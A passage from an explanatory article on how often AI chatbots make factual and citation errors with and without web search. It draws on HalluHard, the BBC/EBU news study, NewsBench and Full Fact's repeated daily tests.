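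Newer models have made only moderate progress without search. In June 2026, HalluHard's online leaderboard listed GPT-5.4-Thinking at 46.8%, seven points below GPT-5.2 Thinking. It listed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 74.8%, compared with 77.1% for GLM-4.7 in the original paper. Both leaderboard figures are for answers without search.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported how often the citation itself was wrong. Subtracting that rate from the total gives the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them.

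| Model | Web search | Source invented or wrongly cited | Real source, but claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 6% | 46% |

Search removed most of the bad citations for both models. It also halved Opus 4.5's unsupported claims, but GPT-5.2 made nearly as many as before. With search, almost nine in ten of GPT-5.2's failed claims pointed to a real, correctly cited source, so a reader who checked only whether the source existed would have missed them.

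One reason may be that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly in that form. A model could find a paper's title and summary, cite it correctly, and fill in the details from memory. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. This probably explains much of the difference between the two models. If so, GPT-5.2 chose more authoritative sources but could read less of them.

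These results seem to conflict with the Stanford audit, in which chatbots had trouble finding the right page but not reading it, but the tasks were very different. The Stanford questions were multiple-choice, each about one detail from a news article. HalluHard requires long answers, in which any claim can go beyond the source.

### Errors over several turns

In law, research and medicine, a larger share of claims failed in later turns of the conversation. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own mistakes because each new answer depends on everything written so far. They found that between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer to a research question reappeared in later answers. GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect references.

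That can explain only part of the increase, since at least 80% of the bad references never reappeared. The later questions may also have been harder. Fan and colleagues told the model that wrote the legal follow-ups to make them specific, and specific questions tend to require more obscure details.

In programming conversations, the share of failed answers fell as the conversation went on. These conversations usually began with a request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the chatbot fewer chances to invent a package. Accuracy therefore doesn't always fall as a conversation gets longer, contrary to a simple version of LeCun's argument about accumulating errors.

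### The broadcasters' study

The best-known test of chatbots' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They judged whether the answers were accurate and properly sourced, gave enough context, and separated opinion from fact.

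The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. That headline overstates the finding, because many of the problems weren't factual errors. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

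The chatbots struggled most with fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and detailed figures. Tech Brew (2025) notes that they had trouble with complex stories even after events had stopped developing. Searching newer pages evidently wasn't enough for them to get the sequence of events right.

The study was a second round, after a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025. The EBU (2025) reported that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% on the BBC's part of the test. It also wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a third round.

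Forum AI, which builds automated graders that imitate experts' ratings, put more than 3,100 questions to newer versions of four chatbots. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers, with rates from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. For questions about elections, the share was nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

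Grok came last in that test but second in the Stanford audit. This may be partly because Forum AI counted whole answers rather than individual claims, so a chatbot that writes longer answers can do worse even if its claims are just as reliable.

### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact's tests show that a chatbot's answer to the same question can change over time. For an analysis it published in August 2026, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about claims its staff were already checking, including some about wars and AI-generated images. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. When staff asked again a few days later, some answers were right and others were still wrong.

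False claims that are still spreading are a hard case for search because, at first, many web pages may repeat a claim and none may refute it. Even after a fact-check is published, the search may not return it, or the model may still base its answer on the pages that repeat the claim.

Full Fact then ran a more systematic test, in which its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It published the results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The test covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Reviewers compared the replies with reference answers and graded them for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

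Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions. The most common faults included presenting old figures or policies as current, and giving a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

When a chatbot has no access to the web, its answers to the same question vary mainly because of sampling. With search, they can also vary because the pages and their ranking can change overnight. A user who gets a correct answer on Monday can't assume that someone else got the same one on Sunday. Search also makes errors harder to study, since repeating the question may not reproduce the results that led to the mistake.

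### Obscure facts on the web

Obscure facts can still be hard for a chatbot that searches the web, but for a different reason. A model may need to encounter a fact many times in training to remember it, whereas one good page can be enough for a search. But many rare facts appear on only one poor page, or on none.

A British research group asked several chatbots and search tools about the UK's gross domestic product in 1973. It chose a year before the internet because it assumed only a few statistical websites would have the figure. Most of the tools failed, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*. The figure is an official statistic about a large economy, so a local or personal fact could easily be harder to find.

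If a false page is the only one on a subject, nothing else on the web contradicts it. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes how a journalist published a made-up blog post and both chatbots repeated its claims. People can believe such a page too, but they may notice that it is a personal blog, which a chatbot's summary can hide.

If no page gives the fact, the chatbot has to abstain, as it would without search. Failing to find a page can be useful evidence that it should abstain. But the chatbot may instead answer from a page about something similar, as happened with the Indian sailors.

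A model also needs some knowledge to search well. To answer an English question about a Chinese hacking contest, it may need to search in Chinese, which it can do only if it knows or can work out the contest's Chinese name. It then has to judge whether a page is about the right person and whether a figure is plausible. A model that knows nothing about the subject has little to judge the page by except how trustworthy the website seems.

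Partial knowledge can also be a problem. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about little-known artworks and papers, and about ones that didn't exist. The models abstained more often on the invented works and made up more answers about the little-known ones. If the same sense of familiarity determines whether a model searches, the model could skip the search for subjects it recognizes but knows little about. Always searching would avoid this, but Mallen and colleagues found that retrieved text sometimes led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly from memory.

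### Whether memory still matters

A chatbot can look up what it doesn't know, so errors of memory may no longer matter much for short questions whose answers are on a page it can find and open. The results on SimpleQA and the Stanford news questions support this. For such questions, how well a model searches probably matters more than how much it remembers.

The opposing view is that search replaces invented facts with errors that look better sourced. GPT-5.2's results on HalluHard are good evidence for this, at least on research questions, where search removed most of the wrong citations but hardly any of the unsupported claims attached to real citations. With Opus 4.5, however, search sharply reduced both kinds of failure.

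Search can also lead a chatbot to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have declined to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that chatbots spread false claims about twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the increase to web access and a greater willingness to answer. Both changes happened over the same period, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

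More recent results are better. When the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than ordinary search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse. Search engines are a more relevant comparison than a perfect reference book, because people who don't use a chatbot will often use a search engine instead. In a study covering one election in one country, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up better informed, to about the same extent as those who searched the internet.

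The quality of the sources may matter more than access to the whole web. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which models judged political claims. The models still struggled when they could search the web, but summaries of relevant articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact raised the best setup's score from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The articles presumably covered many of the same claims, so providing the summaries was close to giving the models the answers. A chatbot would rarely have such a collection for an obscure subject.

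An unsupported citation is easier to catch than an unsourced invention, because a reader can open the cited page and find that the claim isn't there. Many readers won't, especially if the answer is fluent and the source looks respectable. But developers could have a program make the same check before the chatbot shows its answer. Fan and colleagues' grader already works in much this way. Its searches cost about 11 cents for ten answers containing roughly 120 claims, not including the cost of the language model that read the results. Fan and colleagues expect such checking to reduce unsupported citations, but consider obscure facts a harder problem because new ones keep appearing.
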